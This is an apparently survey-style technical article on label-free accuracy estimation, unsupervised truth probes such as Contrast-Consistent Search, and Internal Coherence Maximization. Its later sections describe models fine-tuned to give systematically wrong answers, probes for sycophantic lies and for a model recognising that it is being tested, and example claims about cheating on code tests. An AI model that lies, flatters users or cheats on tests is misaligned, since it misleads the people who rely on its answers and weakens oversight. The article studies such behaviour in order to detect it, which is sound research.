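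Combining different foundation models worked best for language. The researchers fine-tuned versions of OPT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and several related models, and found that they all followed the same accuracy line despite being trained on different text. Estimates from this mixed collection were off by 2 to 3% on sentence pairs and 2 to 7% on four sets of reading-comprehension questions.

A rival method, average thresholded confidence, sets a confidence threshold that the model exceeds on the same share of source questions as it answers correctly. It then estimates the model's accuracy on the target task as the share of answers above that threshold. Its errors were 6% on the sentence pairs and 4 to 24% on the reading questions. It needs only one model, and it was more accurate than ALine on some datasets, including a remake of the image benchmark ImageNet, where its error was 3% against 8% for both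 versions of ALine.

The good results for mixed collections may not carry over to current models. The models in these tests had at most 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. Newer models from different companies often share errors, as did the ones Cohn and colleagues tested. If shared errors become more common on the target task, agreement will fall too little and the accuracy estimates will be too high.

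### Datasets with no line

On some datasets, source accuracy barely predicts target accuracy. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and tested them on images from another hospital, which had prepared its samples differently. Models that were 95% accurate on images from the original hospitals ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% on images from the new one. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures also weakened the relation, although adding fog had not.

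The 2022 work found that agreement failed to follow a line on the same datasets where accuracy failed to follow one. If that always held, a user could detect the problem from the fit in step 4. In the 2024 tests, the check did identify the worst failures:

| Target data | $R^2$ of agreement | Error of ALine-D | Error of confidence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with random noise | 0.85 | 66% | 43% |
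| CIFAR-100 with glass blur | 0.93 | 66% | 25% |
| ImageNet with random noise | 0.89 | 50% | 13% |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 0.59 | 10% | 6% |

The $R^2$ does not measure how wrong the estimates will be. Here, an $R^2$ as high as 0.93 went with an error of 66%, while the tissue images had by far the worst fit and the smallest error. It is better to treat 0.95 as a cutoff and use another method below it.

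A good linear fit doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) analysed a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed, so training changes only the last layer. They measured error and disagreement as average squared differences. For networks with more random features than training examples and no penalty on large weights, they proved that disagreement on the target data is an exact linear function of disagreement on the source data. Error also follows a line with the same slope, but its intercept can differ, contrary to what the earlier experiments had suggested.

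If the same thing happened on the probit scale, the ranking would stay the same but the estimates would be wrong. With a true intercept of −0.5 and an agreement intercept of −0.3, the method would estimate 84% for the candidate whose target accuracy is 78%.

The exact line disappeared when the two networks had the same random first layer and differed only in their training examples. In the similar 2024 experiment, classifiers used the same fixed activations but trained on different subsets of the training examples, and the method also failed on images.

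Another problem arises if the right answers change but the inputs don't. Suppose the labelled shell commands come from a company where any network scan is malicious, and the target commands come from one where the security team runs such scans every day. The candidates would keep flagging the scans, so their agreement would not drop, but many of their answers would now be wrong. Lee and colleagues found evidence of this in their experiments, especially on tissue images and a small version of ImageNet, where disagreement followed a clear line but error did not. The check in step 4 would have passed, because agreement does not depend on what the right answers are.

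### Shortcuts that reverse the ranking

Source accuracy can also favour the wrong candidate if the source data contain a shortcut, meaning a feature that usually goes with the right answer but doesn't determine it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that recognizes a diseased lung by the chest tube in the X-ray. Doctors insert the tube after diagnosing the disease, so the model could miss the disease in patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

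Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, studied this by training 500 models on each of several sets of pictures. In one, most cats were indoors and most dogs were outdoors. Typical pictures made up 90% of the source data but only half of the target data. Two invented candidates show what can happen:

| | Typical pictures | Unusual pictures | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
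|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 98% | 40% | 92.2% | 69% |
| Candidate B | 94% | 70% | 91.6% | 82% |

Candidate A relies more on the background, so it scores slightly higher on the source data but 13 points lower on the target data.

In the real experiments, when there was a shortcut, accuracy on unusual pictures followed a curve instead of a line, even on the probit scale. Over part of the curve, models that did better on typical pictures did worse on unusual ones. Agreement followed a higher curve than accuracy, so the method would have overestimated accuracy throughout. Liang and colleagues explain that models that rely on the same shortcut make the same mistakes, so they agree more often than their accuracy warrants. Without a shortcut, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly.

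Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that errors in the source labels, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to make the relation negative, so models with higher source accuracy tend to have lower target accuracy. This is a risk mainly for probes and fine-tuned models, which, unlike handwritten prompts, learn from the source labels.

Benchmarks may make these reversals look rarer than they are. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that a rising line over a whole dataset often comes from mixing different kinds of examples. Within widely used benchmarks, it identifies groups of similar examples on which models with higher source accuracy did not have higher target accuracy. The best candidate overall could therefore be a poor choice for the part of the target task that matters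 most, such as the few command sequences that are malicious.

### Prompts and probes

There seems to be no published test of whether the agreement between several prompts for one model follows the same line as their accuracy. The nearest result, from the 2024 study, is discouraging. It tested versions of OLMo, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, from different points in its training on question answering without any fine-tuning. Their source scores were only weakly related to their target scores, and their source agreement was only weakly related to their target agreement. A user would at least have seen the weak fit in agreement and known not to rely on the method. A set of prompts for one finished model might behave differently from these versions.

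More recent work on estimating the accuracy of prompted models has mostly relied on other signals. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) records the entropy of models' token probabilities as they reason through science and mathematics questions. A classifier trained on one to four labelled benchmarks learns which entropy patterns go with right answers, and its average prediction on a new benchmark is the accuracy estimate. *On the Evaluation of Capability Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Hu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 label-free methods on ten datasets. The paper's own methods, which use the model's uncertainty, had the lowest errors.

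Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, in *Predicting Language Models’ Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, had models predict characteristics of individuals from tables of data. Performance varied greatly even between tasks from the same dataset, so a source task may be a poor guide even if it looks similar to the new task. Some of the label-free measures they tried gave a strong indication of which new tasks a model would do well on.

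Ding analysed 265,000 answers from prompted models to hard science and mathematics questions, with 50 samples per question, and found rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.59 between agreement among samples and correctness. That result is about which questions a model gets right, so it doesn't show whether a drop in agreement from one task to another would match the drop in accuracy.

Using prompts is likely to cause two problems. Answers from different prompts to one model reflect the same misconceptions, which would push the agreement line towards the diagonal, as happened with the lightly fine-tuned models. Prompts also tend to have similar accuracies, which makes the slope hard to measure. Suppose that all the pairs agree on between 84% and 86% of the source questions and the true line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. They should then agree on between 69% and 72% of the target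 questions. With 1,000 target questions, each agreement rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so chance could easily double the estimated slope or reduce it to zero. Including some deliberately poor prompts would widen the range, but nobody knows whether good and poor prompts follow the same line.

The evidence for probes is better but narrow. The image classifiers in the 2024 study were linear probes on the activations of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and the method worked even when each probe had trained on only ten labelled pictures per class. But those probes all used the same activations and differed only in their random starting values. A user is more likely to be choosing between layers, or between a probe fitted to labelled examples and one found without them, and the method hasn't been tested on either choice. Random starting values may also stop helping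 if training runs long enough, because a linear probe normally ends up with nearly the same weights wherever it starts.

Even without a reliable line, comparing agreement on the two tasks is easy, and a large drop is informative. If two prompts agree on 90% of the source questions but only 60% of the target questions, the 40% disagreement limits their average target accuracy to 80%. If they still agree on 90% of the target questions, they may be as accurate as before or may be making the same new mistakes.

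## Choosing a probe of the model's internal activations

A probe for reading answers from a model's activations can be fitted to labelled examples from another task or found without labels. The best-known label-free methods look for a direction in the activations that gives opposite scores to a statement and its negation. Truth has this property, but so do many other features, and the methods tend to find whichever is most prominent. A user therefore needs outside evidence, such as a few known answers, before trusting a probe found this way.

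### From a question to a contrast pair

A model's activations include a list of numbers for every token at every layer (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B). A probe usually reads the list for the last token at one layer, because that token's numbers can reflect all the text before it.

A contrast pair is the same question answered "Yes" and "No", such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two versions differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the effect of the word, we subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from the activations of each "Yes" version and do the same for the "No" versions, as in the opening example.

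### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a method called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Its probe turns the adjusted activations $x$ into a probability that the text is true:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta \cdot x + b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is a direction and $b$ is a constant. If $p^+$ is the probability for the "Yes" version of a question and $p^-$ the probability for the "No" version, CCS looks for the $\theta$ and $b$ with the lowest average loss over all the questions:

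$$\text{loss} = \underbrace{\big(p^+ - (1-p^-)\big)^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}.$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term is small when at least one of them is close to zero. Some examples show why CCS needs both:

| $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
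| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Without the confidence term, a probe that gave every text a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of zero. To answer a question, CCS averages $p^+$ and $1-p^-$. If $p^+$ is 0.8 and $p^-$ is 0.3, the average is 0.75, so the answer is yes.

The search starts from random values of $\theta$ and can end at different values each time, so Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

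### The first principal component

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method. For each question, they subtracted the adjusted activations of the "No" version from those of the "Yes" version. They then found the direction along which these differences vary most, called the first principal component, and split the questions into two groups by whether their score along it was positive or negative.

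This method has no explicit consistency requirement, but it finds similar directions. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" versions along some direction. Both average zero after the adjustment, so

$$\text{Var}(X-Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY].$$

The squared terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which the confidence term of CCS also rewards. The last term increases the variance when the two scores have opposite signs, which the consistency term also rewards.

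CCS also seems to get most of its accuracy from favouring high variance, which it does through the confidence term in its loss. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, removed one term of the loss at a time and tested the probes on Llama 2 7B. On film reviews, the full loss gave 87% accuracy, the confidence term alone 81% and the consistency term alone 60%.

The most variable direction isn't always the right one, though. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after statements about cities, the first principal component was 51% accurate and the second 97%. CCS was 98% accurate on the same activations.

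### Which end of the direction means true

Reversing the signs of a probe's direction and constant turns every probability $p$ into $1-p$. A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 becomes 0.1 and 0.9, and its loss is still 0.01, but the answer changes from yes to no. The loss therefore can't be used to tell which end of the direction means true, and principal components have the same ambiguity. The original loss formula does give slightly different losses when a pair's probabilities don't add up to 1, but only because it favours low probabilities, and later versions correct this.

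Burns and colleagues used labels to decide which side of each probe meant "true". They scored each probe both ways and reported the higher accuracy. Coin flips scored this way would average 52% on a test with 400 questions. Some random directions in the model's activations do much better, so experiments on probes should include them as a baseline.

Burns and colleagues also suggest a way to set the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in France" and "Dortmund is in Greece" in different groups. If the groups correspond to truth, exactly one of the statements is true, so joining them with "and" makes a false sentence and joining them with "or" makes a true one. The false group is therefore the one in which the probe puts the "and" sentence.

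This works only if the model evaluates the longer sentences and the probe still works on them. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that it would. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes fitted to labelled simple statements also worked on sentences with "and" or "or", though less well with "or" on three topics. The test also checks the probe, because if the "and" sentences fall into both groups about equally often, the probe is probably following something other than truth.

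Another option is to choose the sign that makes the probe agree with the model's written answers on more than half of the questions. This assumes the written answers are mostly right, which is a poor assumption for someone using a probe because they distrust them.

A few questions with known answers are usually enough to set a probe's sign. If a probe is 80% accurate with the right sign, choosing the sign that gets most of five random questions right will be correct 94% of the time. But the questions have to resemble the target task. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes to labelled statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, these probes were almost perfect on similar statements, but on statements containing "not" they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones, giving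 an AUROC near zero. A sign set on the positive statements would therefore have been wrong for the negated ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions, with six models from 2019 to 2021. These are the average accuracies, leaving out one model that had already trained on most of the datasets:

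| Method | Accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Model's own answers, balanced between the two options | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| First principal component | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Probe fitted with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between the balanced answers and the labelled probe. It also depended less on the wording of the prompt.

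An experiment by Burns and colleagues gives limited evidence that CCS can find knowledge that a model's answers conceal. They put absurd questions and answers at the start of the prompt, including an answer that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. For a model called UnifiedQA, the accuracy of the balanced answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. But most of the other models were hardly affected, and correct answers in the opening text had similar effects to incorrect ones. The text may have confused UnifiedQA rather than led it to give answers it represented as false.

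The datasets had equal numbers of yes and no answers, which helped the label-free probes. Suppose truth adds 1 to a question's difference score if the answer is yes and subtracts 1 if it is no. With equal numbers of each, the average is zero and the variance is 1. If only 5% of the answers are yes, as might happen with malicious shell commands, the average is −0.9. Subtracting this average leaves the yes questions at 1.9 and the no questions at −0.1, so a little noise can push many of the no questions above zero. The variance also falls to 0.19, which makes another feature more likely to become the first principal component.

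### Why other features satisfy the same loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS loss isn't specific to truth. A probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes/no property of the questions, such as whether a question has more than 20 words. For questions with more than 20 words, the probe would give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0. For all other questions, it would do the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero even though the probe's answers depend only on the length of the question.

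They also prove that any probe can be modified to give any chosen set of answers without changing the corrected version of the loss. Wherever the original answer differs from the chosen one, the proof replaces both probabilities in the pair with 1 minus their value. With 100 questions, there are $2^{100}$ possible sets of answers, and the probe can be modified to give any of them with the same loss.

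The proofs don't show that CCS will find such a probe. A linear probe can't represent every property, and the search favours properties that vary strongly in the activations. The outcome therefore depends on whether truth is the most salient feature the probe can represent.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "Banana" to the end of half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the other half, then reading the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The label-free probes had been accurate on the original reviews, but their accuracy fell to about 50%. The first principal component separated the prompts by the added word instead of the review's sentiment. CCS gave different results depending on its random start, and many of its 50 runs separated the two words perfectly.

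The added word can affect the probe even though both versions in a contrast pair end with the same one. Laurito and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model represents combinations of features as well as individual features. Suppose that changing "negative" to "positive" moves the activations by 5 along some direction when the prompt ends in "Banana", but by only 1 when it ends in "Shed". The average difference is 3, so subtracting the averages leaves 2 for "Banana" and −2 for "Shed". If truth contributes only 1 or −1 along another direction, the direction that separates the added words has four times the variance and becomes the first principal component.

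Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more realistic distraction, the opinion of a fictional expert. They added a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with the opinion chosen at random, and the probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment. The model may represent what Alice believes, but the probes may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt. For T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

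In another test, the prompt contained worked examples in which Alice classified texts by topic, deliberately giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The prompt did not include her opinion about the question itself. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers on new texts about companies but remained accurate on other topics. The first principal component mostly stayed accurate. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with three other models, so this test is weaker evidence than the tests with added words or stated opinions.

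Farquhar and colleagues expect better methods to have this problem too. A character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge, so adding more rules of logic might not distinguish the two. The same concern applies to methods that require coherence among written labels instead of activations.

### Removing distractions before the search

Laurito and colleagues try to remove distracting features before fitting the probe. Their method, cluster normalization, has three steps:

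1. Average the activations of the two versions in each contrast pair. The effect of truth should roughly cancel, because one version is true and the other false.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to group the pairs by these averages. In the "Banana" and "Shed" example, this should put the two words in separate groups.
3. Subtract the average of the "Yes" versions and the average of the "No" versions within each group, instead of across the whole dataset.

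In the numerical example, every "Banana" pair has a difference of 5 and every "Shed" pair a difference of 1. Subtracting each group's own average leaves zero for both words. The table shows the accuracies on film reviews with Mistral 7B:

| Probe | Added words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 77% | 77% |
| First principal component | 51% | 68% |
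| First principal component with cluster normalization | 81% | 69% |
| Probe fitted with labels | 94% | 85% |

Cluster normalization closed more than half of the accuracy gap with the labelled probe in three of the four comparisons. It can't help if the distracting feature changes within each pair just as truth does. Schouten and Bloem found an example in COPA, a dataset where the model must choose the more plausible cause or effect of an event. The two answer choices often differed in sentiment as well as plausibility, and the most prominent contrasting direction followed sentiment. That direction was 53% accurate at finding the plausible answer, while the next most prominent one was 70% accurate.

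Their method helps detect such cases without labels. It calculates a set of directions, each with a number called an eigenvalue, instead of searching from a random start. The eigenvalue measures how much more the differences within pairs vary along that direction than the original activations do. One eigenvalue far above the others suggests that the pairs differ mainly in one feature. On COPA, two eigenvalues stood out, and on other datasets where CCS was unreliable the values were also more spread out. Schouten and Bloem identified sentiment by reading the questions with the most extreme scores, which any user can do. A single large eigenvalue is less informative, because the dominant feature could still be the wrong one.

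### Models trained to answer wrongly

Added words are an artificial distraction, and a probe's most important use would be to find the truth when a model's answers are false. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. For example, when the prompt contained Bob, a model learned to accept sums whose first digit was one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78, and to reject correct ones.

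The probes were trained on easy questions with Alice and tested on hard questions with Bob. The gap runs from an AUROC of 0.53, for a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, to 0.87, for a probe trained on the right answers to Alice's questions. Each probe's score is the share of this gap it recovered, and the last column converts that share back into AUROC.

| Probe | Questions used for fitting | Share of gap recovered | AUROC |
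|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe fitted with labels | Alice, easy | 75% | 0.79 |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 54% | 0.71 |
| First principal component | Alice, easy | 54% | 0.71 |
| First principal component | all | 36% | 0.65 |
| CCS | all | 15% | 0.58 |

These results are encouraging for probes in general, because even the label-free ones partly recovered answers that the model had learned not to give. But the label-free probes did worse when Mallen and colleagues fitted them to all the questions, including the hard ones and those with Bob, probably because the extra variation introduced other salient features. This weakens the case for label-free methods, whose main attraction is that we can fit them directly to the target questions. All the label-free probes also needed labels to set their sign.

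The number of prompt templates mattered too. With Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when all the questions had the same template, but none of it when each question's template was picked at random from at least ten. The first principal component fell from 59% to 6%, while the best labelled probe fell only from 87% to 83%. When all the varied templates ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct, CCS recovered 52% and the first principal component 64%. Someone fitting a label-free probe should therefore use one template, or at least the same final question throughout.

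The layer also matters, since probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues test a probe on each layer using labelled source questions, and choose the earliest layer that reaches 95% of the best layer's advantage over guessing. If the best AUROC is 0.90, the threshold is $0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.40 = 0.88$. The rule also works for probes trained without labels, but applying it requires labels on a source task.

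### Whether truth directions carry over between tasks

If a model had a single truth direction, we could find it with labels on an easy task and use it on every other task. Bao and colleagues fitted probes to labelled positive statements on six topics and tested them on negative ones. The probes did better than chance on none of the topics for Llama 2 7B, but on all six for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B. Truth may therefore have a more consistent direction in more capable models, though doing better than chance is a low standard.

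Other studies found that each task has its own direction. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares directions fitted in five models to school science questions, biology questions and common misconceptions. No pair of tasks had a cosine similarity above 0.31, and most were below 0.17 in absolute value (1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles). *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also reports directions nearly at right angles, and finds that a probe trained on several tasks still doesn't work on one left out of training.

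Low cosine similarity does not prove that two probes disagree, however. Activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others, and a probe's weights matter only where the activations vary. Suppose the activations consist of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights of (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their cosine is

$$\frac{1 - 9}{10} = -0.8,$$

so they appear to point in nearly opposite directions. But if we weight each number by its variance, the similarity is

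$$\frac{100 - 9}{100 + 9} = 0.83,$$

which is also the correlation between the scores that the two probes give.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used this weighted measure to predict how well a probe fitted to one dataset would work on another. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Computing it takes no labels once both probes exist, but one of them has to be fitted to labelled examples of the target task, so a user without such labels can't use it to choose a source probe.

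They tested Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of statements, including facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe fitted to any one kind worked well on the others. But the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, including the sycophantic lies.

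A general truth direction can therefore exist even though no single source task reveals it. This also explains why training on several tasks failed in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, which left the target task out of training, whereas Ying and colleagues included examples of every kind they tested. A user with no labels on the target task is in a situation like the first, where training on several tasks failed.

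A probe can also fail when it is fitted to an easier task than the one it is used on. Poulis and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B read statements about how many cities in a list were in a given country. The model could compare two cities directly, but had to count when there were five. On the five-city lists, a probe fitted to two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57, while one fitted to five-city lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the right answer that the probe from the easier task mostly missed.

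### How the direction depends on the prompt

Label-free probes are sensitive to prompt wording even when the wording adds no obvious distraction. Laurito and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on claims that included common misconceptions. With a plain prompt, the first principal component and CCS were both 66% accurate. With a prompt that told the model to interpret claims literally and avoid common myths, they were 79% and 73% accurate. A probe fitted with labels was 81% accurate with both prompts, so the information was equally available, but the label-free methods recovered less of it with the plain prompt. Cluster normalization made almost no difference.

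Even probes trained on labelled data can find different directions under different templates. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by a question asking whether they were correct. On simple facts, the truth directions for the two templates were almost at right angles, and at some layers probes fitted to bare statements did much worse when the question was included. Several different wordings of the question gave closely aligned directions.

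Asking the model to judge the statement also helped some probes generalise. When the prompt contained only the statement, a probe fitted to sums with two operations transferred poorly to facts about cities, but it had an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked for a judgment. It is therefore sensible to ask the model whether the statement is correct, and to use the same template for fitting and applying the probe.

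Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured the effect of wording in more detail, using probes for whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. The probe directions were almost perfectly stable across questions but depended heavily on the prompts. Directions from the same pair of prompts but different halves of the data had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of prompts had an average cosine of 0.37. Using more prompts would have made comparisons between models more reliable, but collecting more questions would hardly have helped. These were not truth probes, so the figures may not carry over, but researchers build many truth probes in the same way.

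### Loss, agreement and stability

A low CCS loss shows that the probe splits the pairs confidently and consistently. A probe that separates "Banana" from "Shed" does this perfectly, so the loss can't distinguish truth from another feature, but it can help reject runs that found no clear split. If several random starts give similar losses but different answers, the pairs probably contain several contrasting features. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Schouten and Bloem found that CCS accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 random starts.

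Agreement between CCS and the first principal component is weak evidence that either tracks truth, because both favour high-variance features and can easily find the same wrong one. Two probes that are each 80% accurate and make independent errors should agree on 68% of yes/no questions. Farquhar and colleagues found that, in every case they tested, these two methods agreed more often than they would if their errors were independent. Agreement with a probe fitted to labels on a source task is more informative, because that probe was trained to separate true answers from false ones. But it can still mislead if both probes track a feature that correlates with truth only on the source task.

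Stability across prompts is informative only if the prompts vary a feature that the probe might be tracking instead of the right answer. If every version includes the same opinion from Alice, a probe that tracks her opinion will be stable. Reversing her opinion while leaving the review unchanged would reveal the problem, because the probe's answer would change although the right answer had not. This test needs no labels, but the user has to guess which feature to change. Canavan and colleagues' 2026 stress tests include cases where the salient feature is harder to anticipate.

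## Fine-tuning or prompting on labels chosen for coherence

Contrast-Consistent Search looks for a probe whose answers don't contradict each other. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) applies the same idea to labels the model writes, and also looks for labels that the model can each predict from the others. The user then puts these labels in a prompt as worked examples or uses them for fine-tuning. On several benchmarks this works about as well as using a couple of thousand true labels. But much simpler methods do nearly as well, and it is unclear whether more coherent answers are usually more accurate.

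### What ICM maximizes

Wen, Ankner and colleagues introduced ICM in 2025 in a paper, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, and a shorter article, *Unsupervised Elicitation*. Each item is a claim to label True or False, such as "this solution is correct". The first part of the score, mutual predictability, adds up the log probability of every label given all the others:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \ln p(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other items and their labels}).$$

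To calculate one term, we put the other items and their labels in a prompt, add item $x_i$, and read off the probability of its label $y_i$. The second part, $I(D)$, counts contradictions, such as two solutions with different final answers that are both labelled correct. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D),$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 50.

Here are four claims from the paper, slightly reworded, with invented probabilities:

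| Claim | Old label | Probability | New label | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is more harmless than honesty | False | 0.6 | False | 0.9 |
| Honesty is more harmless than lying | True | 0.6 | True | 0.9 |
| Cheating on code tests is more harmless than writing correct code | True | 0.4 | False | 0.9 |
| Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on code tests | False | 0.4 | True | 0.9 |

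The old labels don't contradict each other, but they favour honesty in the first pair and cheating in the second. When the search reaches the third claim, the model gives False a probability of 0.6, so the label changes to False. The third and fourth claims are now both False, which is a contradiction, so the search changes the fourth to True. The score rises from −143 to −21.

Reversing all four new labels would also give a coherent set, in which lying and cheating are the harmless options. Agreement and the loss for probes can't distinguish a set of answers from its mirror image, but ICM often can, because the model already associates words in the prompt, such as "harmless", with honesty. If that association lowered each probability only to 0.8, the reversed set would score −45, which is worse than the unreversed set's −21 but much better than the score of the mixed labels.

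### The search

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to about eight items.
2. Pick another item, or one that already has a label.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable when the prompt contains all the other labelled items.
4. If this causes a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two items and keep the one with the highest score.
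5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by $d$, keep the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and shrinks.

The last step lets the search escape a poor set of labels early on. With the usual settings, the search accepts a 5-point fall in the score 61% of the time at the first iteration and 2% at the thousandth. Wen and colleagues found that the search took two to four iterations per item on average.

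The repair in step 4 is necessary because the score barely penalizes contradictions. With $\alpha$ at 50, a contradictory pair lowers the score about as much as reducing one label's probability from 0.90 to 0.865. But without any rule against contradictions, the search can label everything True, which makes every label easy to predict. This almost always happened on Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot replies, but seldom on TruthfulQA.

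### Results against true and human labels

Wen and colleagues used Llama 3.1 base models to judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The table shows the models' accuracy after fine-tuning on 2,000 to 2,600 labels from different sources:

| Source of labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
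|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| ICM | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

The GSM8K and TruthfulQA labels are the true answers, and ICM came within about a point of them. Each Alpaca training label is one crowdworker's opinion, while each test label is the majority view of four people. ICM's advantage on Alpaca therefore shows that it can beat noisy human labels, but doesn't show that it can beat correct ones.

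In the gender-prediction task mentioned at the start, the model saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on the test pairs. A model prompted with ICM labels reached about 80%, the same as with true labels.

ICM did less well when compared with better human labels. Wen and colleagues used ICM with the Claude 4 Sonnet base model to label 5,000 comparisons, then trained a reward model on them. A reward model scores replies so that a chatbot can learn from the scores. The ICM reward model's average accuracy on a standard test was 79%, lower than that of a reward model trained on the human labels Anthropic uses for its products. On the two hardest parts of the test, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. The chatbots trained with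 the two reward models were equally good on average, though the ICM one was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, only one of which mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. Llama 70B with ICM labels did no better than guessing.

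Choosing the poem that mentions the sun is a coherent rule, and a model might learn it from enough correctly labelled pairs, but nothing in the unlabelled poems or the prompt favours it over any other idea of quality. ICM can find only a concept that the model already connects with the task description, so the user still has to write a description that points to the right one. ICM produced a full set of labels for the poems anyway, and a user without an answer key would have had no obvious sign that the labels followed the wrong rule.

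### What simpler methods recover

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM matter. Their best simple method combines the rule against contradictions with bootstrapping, which means using the model's predictions from one round as worked examples in the next. It doesn't calculate mutual predictability at all:

1. Ask the model to label a batch of items without any examples.
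2. Remove contradictions. For a mathematics problem, label the solution with the highest score True, along with any others that reach the same final answer, and label the rest False.
3. Put eight of these labelled items in a prompt, half True and half False, and use it to label a new batch. Remove contradictions again.
4. Use up to 128 of the new labels as examples for the test questions.

Bootstrapping recovered 83% to 100% of the performance gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correctly labelled ones. A version that repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own labels recovered 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap for fine-tuning. Bootstrapping may still favour mutually predictable labels indirectly, because the model chooses each new label after reading earlier ones.

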